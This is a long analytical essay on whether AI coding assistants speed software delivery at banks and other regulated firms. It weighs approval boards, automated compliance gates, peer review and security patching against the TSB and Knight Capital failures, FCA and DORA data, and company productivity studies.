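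AI could help at most of these steps. In the invented bank, a pull request waits two days for a colleague to review it, but an AI reviewer can comment within minutes. One software company has already shifted much of its review to automated tools. The bank's testers now check by hand whether old payment types still go through, and AI can write tests that do this. It can also read a code change, list the systems affected, and draft the risk assessment and the plan for undoing the change, so an officer would only have to correct these documents instead of writing them.

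The gain may be larger where AI removes a handoff. The analyst spent most of the three weeks on the payment field waiting for three departments to reply. An engineer whose assistant has access to the bank's rules on fraud screening and record-keeping could draft all the answers in a day and send one document to the three departments to confirm. The Brazilian bank Itaú has gone further and tried a team of one engineer.

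The payment field spent thirty working days between the first commit and the queue for the release weekend. If AI and automation cut that to five, the field would reach customers in about fourteen weeks instead of nineteen. That would save twenty-five working days, compared with two from faster coding alone. This rough estimate is generous, because part of the testing delay was a wait for a shared mainframe environment, which the bank would have to duplicate or simulate.

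Of the remaining fourteen weeks, eleven pass before anyone writes code, and two are spent waiting for the release weekend. AI might shorten the analyst's three weeks, but only managers can change the quarterly funding meeting and the monthly release. So the case for AI taking over the slow steps depends partly on the economists' claim that firms will reorganise.

### How automated compliance evidence works

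Compliance evidence is the proof a firm keeps that it made a change properly. People often assemble it afterwards by copying test results and approvals into a ticket. In an automated system, the software that builds and releases the change records the evidence as it runs.

When the programmer commits the code for the payment field, the shared store calculates an identifier from the commit's contents, so changing a single character would produce a different identifier. A build server turns the commit into a finished program and calculates a similar identifier, or fingerprint, for the program. The testing system then issues a digitally signed statement that the program with this fingerprint passed certain tests at a certain time. The security scanner issues a similar statement about its scan, and the review platform records who approved the code.

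Before release, a program called a gate compares these statements with the bank's rules. Engineers write the rules as code, a practice known as "policy as code". For a change to core payments, the rules might require that every test passed, that the scan found no serious weakness, and that the approver works in a different function from the author. If any condition is not met, the gate blocks the release. Otherwise the release tool installs the software and logs its fingerprint, so an auditor can trace what is running today back to the original request.

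The records can cover each of the six things that Article 9 of the EU resilience act requires of every change.

| Requirement | Automatic record |
|---|---|
| Recorded | Identifier of the commit, its author and the request it answers |
| Tested | Signed test results for the program's fingerprint |
| Assessed | Scan results and a risk class worked out from the systems affected |
| Approved | Approver's identity and function, with the time |
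| Implemented | Log of which fingerprint went live, and when |
| Verified | Error rates and payment volumes after release |

The evidence is then complete within minutes of the last check. Auditors can examine the rule once, confirm that nobody has altered it without permission, and rely on it for thousands of changes, much as they already can with other automated controls under the American audit standard. Google also recommends replacing manual checkpoints with automated gates that teams cannot skip.

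The record proves that the checks ran, but it can be complete even if the bank's tests are poor. Most of this machinery is ordinary software that a bank could have built before coding assistants existed. AI makes it cheaper to build, especially the tests, but cost may not be the only reason a bank has put it off for years.

### New firms without old processes

Factory owners gained most from electricity when they built new plants, but they did not build them while the old ones were still good enough. Competitors can raise that standard. A new insurer has no mainframe, quarterly funding round or old policies. It can build automated evidence into its first release, so customers get almost the full benefit of any speed its programmers gain from AI.

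Suppose the new firm needs two weeks from request to release, while the old one needs nineteen. If each waits to see how customers react before trying again, the new firm gets 26 attempts a year and the old one fewer than three. Even without winning most of the market, the new firm could take enough customers to convince the older firm's board that slow approvals are losing it money. The board would then have a reason to fund the reorganisation it had been putting off.

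### Objections and replies

An AI reviewer cannot hold legal responsibility for its decisions, and if a faulty payment system loses customers' money, the supervisor will want to question a person. Supporters reply that somebody can be accountable for a control without inspecting every change. Managers already answer for automated controls, and under Article 9 they approve the change-management process, not each change. A named officer could be responsible for the approval gate's rules and decide the exceptions.

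That reply is strong for routine changes, but a bank that treats a gate as the approver would have to persuade its supervisor that the gate counts as an independent function under Article 17 of the Commission's rules. The same rule limits the one-engineer team, because one person can write, test and document a change but someone else must approve it. An officer's signature also provides little accountability if the officer can't understand what the gate checks.

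An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI tool that wrote the code. Suppose 50 of a bank's code changes each contain a serious error. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through. If an AI reviewer shares the coding tool's weaknesses and cannot detect half of the errors, it misses those 25 and 20% of the other 25, so 30 get through.

One remedy is to check the code with tests instead of relying on another model's opinion. Farrag describes a method that turns a written specification into tests before accepting AI output. In trials across four domains, the tests caught 86% to 100% of deliberately planted faults. But they won't cover any requirement that the specification leaves out.

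People can also check a program by watching what it does instead of reading its code. In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the software engineer Viktor Farcic has AI agents record every test case, then watches the recordings in the morning before choosing what to try by hand. He does this on a hobby project, with much less at stake than a payment system. Human reviewers share errors with authors too, especially when they are on the same team and have misunderstood the same request, so the fair comparison is with the reviewers a bank actually has.

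Electricity took about forty years to supply most factory power, and thirteen years passed between Solow's remark and his change of mind. These precedents offer little reassurance to a manager deciding on next year's budget. Supporters reply that firms could reorganise faster this time, because a bank can change an approval rule without putting up a new building. They add that AI can help write the tests and pipelines it depends on, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories.

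David heard similar arguments in the 1990s, when critics said that computers were spreading too fast for the comparison with motors to hold. By David's figures, the share of machine services that came from computers grew by about 26% a year between 1979 and 1997. The share of factory power that came from motors driving individual machines or groups of them grew at almost the same rate between 1899 and 1914. David warned against using such coincidences to forecast, and they don't show that AI will be equally slow. The supporters' reply is convincing about the technical work, but less convincing about the months a bank's departments need to agree on a new rule.

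A new firm needs a licence and capital before it can take deposits or sell insurance, and it then falls under many of the same rules as its older rivals. A drug maker must also show that each medicine works, so better software does little to bring a rival medicine to market sooner. Supporters point out that entrants can start with a narrower product. Monzo, a British digital bank, offered a prepaid card before it got its full banking licence in 2017. An established bank can also use its own licence to launch a separate brand on new systems.

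The EU resilience act also helps small entrants by giving them lighter duties, but they take on heavier procedures as they grow into serious rivals. Pressure from new firms is therefore likely to be strongest in payments and consumer finance, where a narrow product can attract customers quickly, and weakest in medicines.

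## The view that controls are worth the delay, and the evidence on approvals

Even if an established bank could match a new rival's two-week process, many risk managers and supervisors would not want it to. They regard slow approvals as necessary to keep payments running. A faulty release does more harm at a bank than at a social network, because customers can't pay their rent, and they can't switch banks that afternoon if they can't log in to move their money. The bank bears only part of that harm, so left to itself it would probably release software sooner and test it less than its customers would choose. A compulsory pause corrects for that.

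This argument can hold even if approvals are clumsy, as long as failures are expensive and approvals stop enough of them. Official investigations of two failures give an idea of how much they cost and which controls were missing.

### TSB's migration in 2018

Lloyds Banking Group separated the British retail bank TSB from itself in 2014, but TSB went on using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish group Sabadell, which bid for TSB in 2015, wanted to move it to a version of its own platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England body that supervises banks' soundness, found in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the planners started from a target date in November 2017 and worked backwards. TSB later acknowledged that it had chosen the date on "very little information". When the work fell behind, TSB told the public that the move would happen early in 2018. Its board approved a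 new plan almost a month after that announcement.

TSB moved most of its systems and customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, largely in one step that it could not reverse. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did equipment in the branches. The failures affected all 550 branches and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Problems lasted until December, fraudsters took advantage of the confusion, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2022). Two regulators also fined it a total of £48.65 million, after a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

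TSB had several layers of approval, though. Its board, audit committee, executive committee, risk department and internal auditors all oversaw or reviewed the migration, with some help from outside consultants, and the document recommending the launch was 972 pages long. But they missed a decision about testing. The new platform ran on two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before launch it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one. The IT department didn't see this as a risk, so it took the decision informally, kept no record and told nobody higher up. After the launch, errors in how the two centres were set up to work together cut off customers who were using the app or internet banking.

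The board did not know about the decision, so it could not question it. It also had very little time, because the final test report arrived the afternoon before the board met. Earlier, smaller moves to the new platform had caused outages and slow recoveries, but TSB treated these as expected dips in service. A more cautious bank would have postponed the launch and run the missing test, so the case supports delay. It gives much less support to requiring more sign-offs, even though the regulator also fined TSB's former technology chief personally over assurances given to the board.

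### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it changed the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure that followed to several small mistakes, one of them made seven years earlier.

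The new code replaced a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. It also reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. Beginning on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages and missed one of the eight. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. But in 2005 programmers had moved the step that counted the shares and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

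While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too. An internal system had sent 97 emails naming the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the incident. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in minutes. An automatic cut-off would also have helped. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

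Knight also had plenty of compliance paperwork. Compliance staff had listed its controls and found them satisfactory, and in March 2012 the chief executive signed the required annual certificate, though its wording was defective. None of these reviews considered whether the order program might malfunction. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

Knight's mistaken trades also cost other traders money. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Defenders of controls mainly stress that none of these traders had chosen to depend on Knight's release process.

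Neither case shows how well approvals usually work. When an approval prevents a disaster, no regulator investigates, so most successes go unseen. Nobody investigates the harm to customers who wait a year for a useful feature, either. Judging whether an approval is worth its delay requires knowing how often it lets bad changes through and how often it holds back good ones.

### Checks in series

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) model this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People who judge projects sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones, and how an organisation combines their judgements affects which mistake it makes more often. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level, while in what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it.

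Suppose programmers at the invented bank submit 1,000 changes, of which 40 are bad, meaning they would cause an incident. Each change must pass three checks. Each check lets a good change through 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, independently of the other checks.

A bad change has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of passing all three checks, so five of the 40 go live and the checks stop 35. A good change has an 85.7% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about 823 of the 960 go live and the checks hold back about 137. Most of those 137 will go live later, after the team answers questions or waits for another meeting.

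| Check | Bad changes stopped | Good changes held back | Good changes held back for each bad one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Second | 10 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Third | 5 | 43 | 8.7 |
| All three | 35 | 137 | 3.9 |

Each extra check finds fewer bad changes because earlier checks have already removed some, but it holds back almost as many good changes as the check before it. A fourth check would hold back more than 16 good changes for each bad one it stopped.

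Whether the third check is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If holding back a good change costs the bank £2,000 in extra work, the third check costs about £87,000 and stops five bad changes, so it pays for itself if a bad change costs more than about £17,000. If the wait also costs £100 for each of the 876 changes that reach that check, that threshold doubles to about £35,000. A fault in the payment-purpose field would probably cost less than that. A fault in the ledger could cost far more, and for an irreversible move like TSB's, a bank should be willing to pay for many more than three checks. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, similarly weigh the gains from more checks against their cost to work out the best size for each kind of organisation.

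So the defenders are right that several imperfect checks can together be very good at stopping failures, but this depends on the checks being independent. Suppose that 20 of the 40 bad changes have faults that anyone reading the change ticket would notice, and the other 20 have faults that the ticket doesn't mention. If all three checkers read only the ticket, the first stops 20 bad changes and the other two stop no more. Together they still hold back 137 good changes. TSB's committees had a similar problem, because their papers left out the decision that mattered. A fourth committee reading the same papers would not have helped, but one engineer asking whether both data centres had been tested together might have changed a lot.

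A bank can also end up with a polyarchy by accident. If a programmer whose pull request is rejected can ask a second colleague, and then a third, the change goes ahead as soon as one of them approves it. On the same figures, almost no good changes would be lost, but 35 of the 40 bad ones would go live. A peer-review system therefore needs to stop programmers from getting around a rejection by asking someone else.

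### What a million changes at British firms reveal

The FCA review is the best evidence on approvals in regulated firms because it used the firms' own records. The regulator collected figures on changes and incidents from 23 companies (eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers) and asked them how they controlled changes. Only 1.6% of changes led to an incident, but firms make so many changes that this came to 13,767 incidents in a year. On average, each firm had 80 incidents that customers could notice. Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity, compared with 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, which supports those who defend the controls.

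Major changes did worse, with 3.8% of nearly 68,000 leading to an incident. Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA concluded that many boards may act more like "flight control", fitting changes into the schedule, than like a check on quality.

These figures are weaker evidence against approval boards than they seem, because major changes are riskier to begin with. Firms told the FCA that these changes are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces. Intensive care units likewise have higher death rates than other hospital wards because their patients are sicker. The changes that boards reviewed might have failed even more often without that review.

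A high approval rate is weak evidence too. In the example of three checks, the third check approves 94% of what reaches it, even though it stops half of the remaining bad changes. If 4% of changes are bad, a perfect board would approve 96%. Teams may also prepare more carefully because they know a board will ask questions, or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, and neither is recorded as a rejection.

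The FCA's figures allow a wide range of estimates of how many incidents the boards prevented. Suppose every major change went to a board and boards approved exactly 90%. The boards would then have rejected about 7,600 of about 75,600 submissions, leaving the 68,000 that went live. If all the rejected changes would have failed, the boards prevented about three-quarters of the possible incidents. If the rejected changes were no worse than the approved ones, the boards prevented about a tenth, because fewer changes went live. Nobody followed up the rejected changes to see which is closer to the truth.

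The exception is a board that rejects nothing. It may still be useful if it stops two teams from changing connected systems on the same night, but a shared calendar can do much of that without a week's wait.

Emergency changes give a rough idea of what happens when firms shorten approvals. In 2019 the sampled firms made over 33,000 of them, often to fix an incident, and expedited some of the usual steps. About 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for all changes. This gives some support to faster approvals. However, the FCA noted that an incident was often already open, so staff may have attributed new problems to the existing incident. Emergency fixes also get the full attention of whoever is on duty, unlike routine changes.

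The firms whose changes succeeded most often tended to have had the same governance arrangements for more than a year. This fits the defenders' view, though it could also mean that well-run firms have less reason to reorganise. These firms also tended to make smaller and more frequent releases, as the critics would expect. Among the firms that released at least weekly, 78% used a mostly or fully automated deployment process. The most successful firms also relied less on legacy systems, which could explain their record just as well.

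The finding about small releases has a further problem. The FCA's score for each firm included the number of incidents per change, which falls automatically when a firm splits a change into pieces. If a firm makes 100 changes and four cause incidents, its rate is 4%. If it splits the same work into 500 smaller changes and four still cause incidents, its rate is 0.8%, although its customers face just as many incidents. The score also counted how severe incidents were and how long they lasted, so this effect doesn't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

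The advantage of small releases is that failures are easier to trace and undo. If each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, a release that bundles 30 changes has a 38% chance of containing at least one bad one. When it fails, staff have to work out which of the 30 changes was responsible, and may have to undo all of them. Releasing the changes separately would not reduce the number of bad ones, so frequent small releases mostly shorten failures. The FCA also found that firms that did more of their work under DevOps, in which development and operations staff work as one team and usually release more often, had a slightly higher change failure rate, though the sample was too small to be sure.

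### The 2019 survey on outside approval

Critics most often cite evidence from the DORA research programme. Its 2019 survey found that organisations that required approval from outside the team, by a board or a senior manager, delivered more slowly than those that didn't. The researchers also tested whether more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes, and found no evidence that it was.

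They suggest that slow approval leads teams to release in larger, riskier batches, and that managers react to a failure by adding another approval, which makes the next batch even larger. The survey data supported the part of this theory that links heavy approval to larger, less frequent releases and higher failure rates.

If failures lead managers to add approvals, organisations with heavy approvals will have had more failures before any approval had time to work. This weakens the evidence that approvals cause failures, because a survey taken at one moment can't easily show which came first. Such a survey can also hide a benefit. If approvals cut a troubled firm's failure rate from 8% to 5%, the firm would still look no better than a healthy one that had a 5% rate without them.

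Differences in record-keeping alone could also make strict firms look worse. Staff at a bank with strict rules probably log every small incident, while staff at a start-up may not. Most organisations in a general survey of software teams are not supervised by a regulator like the FCA. The survey is strong evidence that outside approval slows delivery, which almost nobody disputes, but only moderate evidence that it doesn't prevent failures.

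A bank could get a better answer by randomly sending changes of similar risk either to the board or to a faster process, and counting the incidents. The average firm in the FCA's sample made about 3,000 major changes in 2019. At that rate, detecting a doubling of a 3.8% failure rate would take about 580 changes in each group, or five months, assuming an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 6,500 changes in each group, or more than four years. Supervisors might object to exempting core systems at random, so the trial would have to start with changes of medium risk.

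### Peer review as a replacement

Critics rarely want to remove all checks. The DORA research programme recommends that a colleague review each change during development and that automated tests run on every change. Automated analysis should flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The board would stop approving individual changes and instead coordinate teams, improve the process and advise on big decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

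In the invented bank, an automated gate would detect that the payment-purpose field alters a core payment record and send the change to a second reviewer outside the team. A change to the colour of a button would skip that step. A plan to replace the ledger would still go to senior managers, who would have more time to question it because they no longer reviewed minor changes.

Review by one independent engineer need not take more staff time than the bank's weekly board does. If ten people meet for an hour to consider twelve changes, the board uses ten hours of staff time and gives each change five minutes. An engineer who spent half an hour on each change would use six hours, and could start each review on the day the change was ready.

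Peer review satisfies segregation of duties only if the bank's development platform stops programmers from approving their own work, cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards, and prevents administrators from bypassing these rules unnoticed. A board that only reads tickets is arguably weaker here, because a dishonest programmer can write a ticket that misdescribes the change.

But whatever the EU rules require, a colleague on the same team may not be independent enough. Knight's technician made a slip that anyone who looked at the eighth server would have caught, including a teammate. At TSB, the people who decided on the testing misjudged the risk, and they worked in the same department towards the same deadline, so a colleague there might well have agreed with them. Peer review within the team is therefore good protection against slips, but decisions about how much risk to take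 need a reviewer who won't suffer if the date moves. A bank could use team review for most changes and add a reviewer from a separate function for risky ones, which would also fit the cautious reading of the EU rule.

Busy reviewers also check less, and the extra code from coding assistants will make them busier. Automated tests guard against this, but many banks still test largely by hand. A bank that abolished its approval board before it had good tests might be replacing a weak check with an even weaker one.

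### Quick patches and hurried ones

The comparison so far assumes that nothing bad happens while a change waits. That is reasonable for a new form field but not for a security patch, which closes a hole that attackers may already know about. AI has made the wait riskier because AI tools find such holes faster, and organisations have to fix them before hackers exploit them. In the invented bank, the hole would stay open for another four weeks if the patch just missed the monthly release weekend.

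Suppose a faulty patch would cause an outage costing a bank £1 million, and a successful attack would cost it £20 million. One more day of testing cuts the chance of an outage by one percentage point, which is worth £10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 5,000, a day's wait costs £4,000, so the bank should keep testing. If attackers with AI tools raise the chance to 1 in 500, a day's wait costs £40,000, so the bank should release the patch. A sensible approval process can therefore become reckless within a year, even if the bank doesn't change it.

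Rushing changes can also cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a run of failures in November 2026 that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages within a week. The US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on patching that followed an alert about security holes in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find the holes. Some systems did not come back up afterwards as expected.

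This is the only one of those outages that an official has tied to the rush to patch. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems and delayed customers' transactions. The reports don't show that AI has made outages more common, but they show how a hurried fix can take down the system it was meant to protect.

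Microsoft's outage also shows the limits of waiting. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing months earlier. Knight's counting error was hidden for seven years. A board meeting would probably not have found either defect, so a firm also needs to notice failures quickly and know how to undo a change, which Knight's staff did not know how to do.

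Banks already have a faster route, the emergency change, and they will probably use it more. The FCA found that some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies in 2019, against a typical 3% to 5%. Those changes bypass the normal process and its protections. The DORA research programme advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. For security patches, the strongest argument for automated checks is that they still run when everyone is in a hurry.

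### Amazon's disputed sign-offs

Some technology companies may be moving towards more approvals. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. The example is useful to defenders of controls because Amazon is known for releasing software quickly.

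Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document prepared for the meeting about the outages, and Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassing detail, and no public evidence shows which.

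Amazon has confirmed one new control, in its cloud business. It said it had added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so that a second person checks who can get into live systems. The statement came in its rebuttal to a February 2026 Financial Times report that blamed Amazon's AI coding tools for at least two outages at the cloud business. Amazon said that one interruption was caused by a misconfigured access permission, which could have happened with any tool, and that the claim of a second event was entirely false. The reported rule about senior engineers, in a different part of the company, remains disputed.

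A rule like the one reported at Amazon would take up much of senior engineers' time, whether or not Amazon has it. If ten junior engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a week and a senior engineer needs half an hour to review each, the reviews take twenty hours, or half of that engineer's week. As coding assistants spread, nearly every change becomes AI-assisted, and the rule no longer separates risky changes from safe ones. A rule based on what a change touches, such as core payments or customers' login details, would keep the senior engineer's time for the changes that could do the most harm.

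## Whether faster coding has produced faster delivery across industry

Most of the evidence on coding assistants and delivery comes from software firms, which need few of the approvals that banks need. If these firms now get software to customers much sooner and banks do not, approvals are a likely reason. If neither gains much, the cause is probably something they share, such as the limited time of the people who review code.

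### A software company that set out to double its output

The most detailed study is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by Hao He of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues. They followed an online customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the main code per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use.

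The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the company announced its goal in June, and the company reached that goal only in the tenth month.

When managers turn a count into a target, people can inflate it, for instance by splitting one change into several. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure how useful the additional code was.

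The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. It had keen managers, unlimited budgets and many new projects, which made it close to the best case for AI, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for other firms.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Some of the doubling might have happened anyway, because the company was pressing everyone to produce more. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the early adopters had produced far more than their colleagues before they had the tools. The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, which measures how each developer's output changed over time and subtracts the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

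Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before using AI and 30 a month after, a rise of 50%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 20 to 24, a rise of 20%. The estimated effect of AI is the ratio between the two, 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a gain of 25%. The method is called "staggered" because people started using the tools in different months, which gives the researchers many such comparisons.

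In the study, a statistical model makes all these comparisons at once:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β × Aᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t. αᵢ captures stable traits of the developer, such as skill or role, and γₜ captures anything that affected everybody that month, such as holidays or pressure from the chief technology officer. Aᵢₜ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Because the model uses logarithms, AI use in the model multiplies the number of pull requests by e^β. In the example above, β is about 0.22.

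This version gives an average gain of 22%. But the gain kept growing as people used the tools more, so the study's main estimate also accounts for how much AI-written code each developer had already accumulated. In that estimate, output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI and reaches 1.46 times the old level at April 2026 usage levels.

The rest of the doubling, a factor of about 1.43, happened for all developers at roughly the same time in early 2026. AI may have caused part of it, since better models and AI review tools reached the whole company at once. The researchers conclude that AI's total effect was a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

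Even the lower figure is uncertain. It relies on the assumption that, without AI, adopters' output would have moved in step with their colleagues'. The two did move in step in the months before adoption, but someone who decides to work harder may start using AI in the same month. Two stricter versions of the model, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18% instead of 22%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. These versions probably understate the effect, because few non-users remained by early 2026 and about a third of the developers the study counts as never having adopted AI had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

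The gains were also uneven. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, which is recent compared with the code in a bank that runs a mainframe.

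### What happened to review and lead time

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped by handing much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those people approved the change without commenting.

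The table scales the study's percentages to 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so careful review had not collapsed, but the number of changes nobody looked at grew about ninefold.

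The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are crude measures, though, because they miss defects that surface months later, and the researchers had no incident records.

The study measured lead time from the first commit to the merge. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took 22% longer. The time from the first commit to opening the pull request was about 3% shorter, but the time from the first human response to the merge was about 20% longer. This measure excludes any time AI saves before the first commit, so the total time from the original request to the merge may still have fallen.

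The pressure on reviewers is clearest in the slowest changes. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, a threshold that later fell. For pull requests with a comment from a person, the same threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company recovered its speed mainly by sending a smaller share of changes through careful human review.

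A bank bound by the EU's rule on independent approval could not easily do the same. The researchers also had no release records, so they could not tell whether the company's customers got anything sooner.

Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). To handle the volume, it then reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases.

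### How much of the extra code ships

Several companies that sell tools for testing software or measuring engineering teams publish figures from their customers' systems. These figures can cover thousands of teams, but the companies have a financial interest in persuading people that gains in coding are lost at later stages, because they sell ways to find or fix those losses.

Faros AI makes a product that analyses the work of engineering departments, and its 2025 data covered more than 10,000 developers. According to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, with AI, developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but delivery by the organisation as a whole stayed flat. The number of pull requests per finished task therefore rose by about 64%, so a manager who counted only pull requests would have greatly overestimated the gain.

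Faros AI's 2026 figures are more encouraging. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* reports that developers completed 33.7% more tasks and 66% more epics, which are large pieces of work made up of many tasks. Finished epics are closer than finished tasks to what customers notice. But the number of completed epics should not grow twice as fast as the number of tasks unless epics have become smaller or each task covers more, so the true gain may be nearer to the lower figure.

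Programmers usually write a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and merge it into the main branch when it is finished. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, can therefore measure work in progress separately from work that is nearly ready to release. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity rose 15% in a year on feature branches but fell 7% on the main branch. Among the top tenth of teams, feature-branch activity grew by almost 50% and main-branch activity by 1%. CircleCI's headline figure, a 4% rise for the average team, combines both kinds of branch, but as Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery*, only main-branch activity reflects finished work.

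More recent figures are better. In the second quarter, 76.7% of main-branch builds succeeded, up from 70.8% in the annual report, which was the lowest share in over five years (CircleCI, *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report*, 2026). *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a CircleCI newsletter covering 22 million runs, reports that by August feature-branch activity was up 40% since the first quarter and main-branch activity was up 17%. Yet the median main branch still had about 1.7 runs a day, the same as in the second quarter. A run is not a release, and pull requests have been getting bigger, so the same number of runs could still include more new software.

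Data on releases themselves come from DX, which sells a platform for measuring developers' productivity. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a July 2026 report on more than 500 organisations, shows that most groups of DX's customers were releasing noticeably more often than before. Firms with 100 to 749 engineers recorded increases of 26%, 68% and 61% in three consecutive quarters, while firms with 750 or more recorded a smaller increase of 14% in the latest quarter. This is the best evidence that faster coding can go together with faster releases.

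DX's data doesn't prove that AI made delivery faster. More than 90% of the developers in it now use AI, so few non-users remain for comparison. DX's customers have also chosen to pay for a system that measures delivery, and many were probably trying to speed up releases anyway. Developers gave about the same answer all year when asked how quickly their teams delivered.

### Results that changed as the tools improved

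In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI, and tasks took 19% longer with AI. This became the most quoted evidence that coding assistants do not help, but it is now out of date. In later work METR concluded that the tools had become more useful, according to O'Reilly. METR regarded its newer estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit, because many programmers would no longer join a study that might make them work without AI. Those who declined were probably the ones who gained most from it.

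METR's trial, in which programmers worked on mature code, is still consistent with one finding from the customer-support company, where gains were smallest in the older repositories. A better model may not be enough to speed up work on the oldest systems, especially if much of what programmers know about them is not written down.

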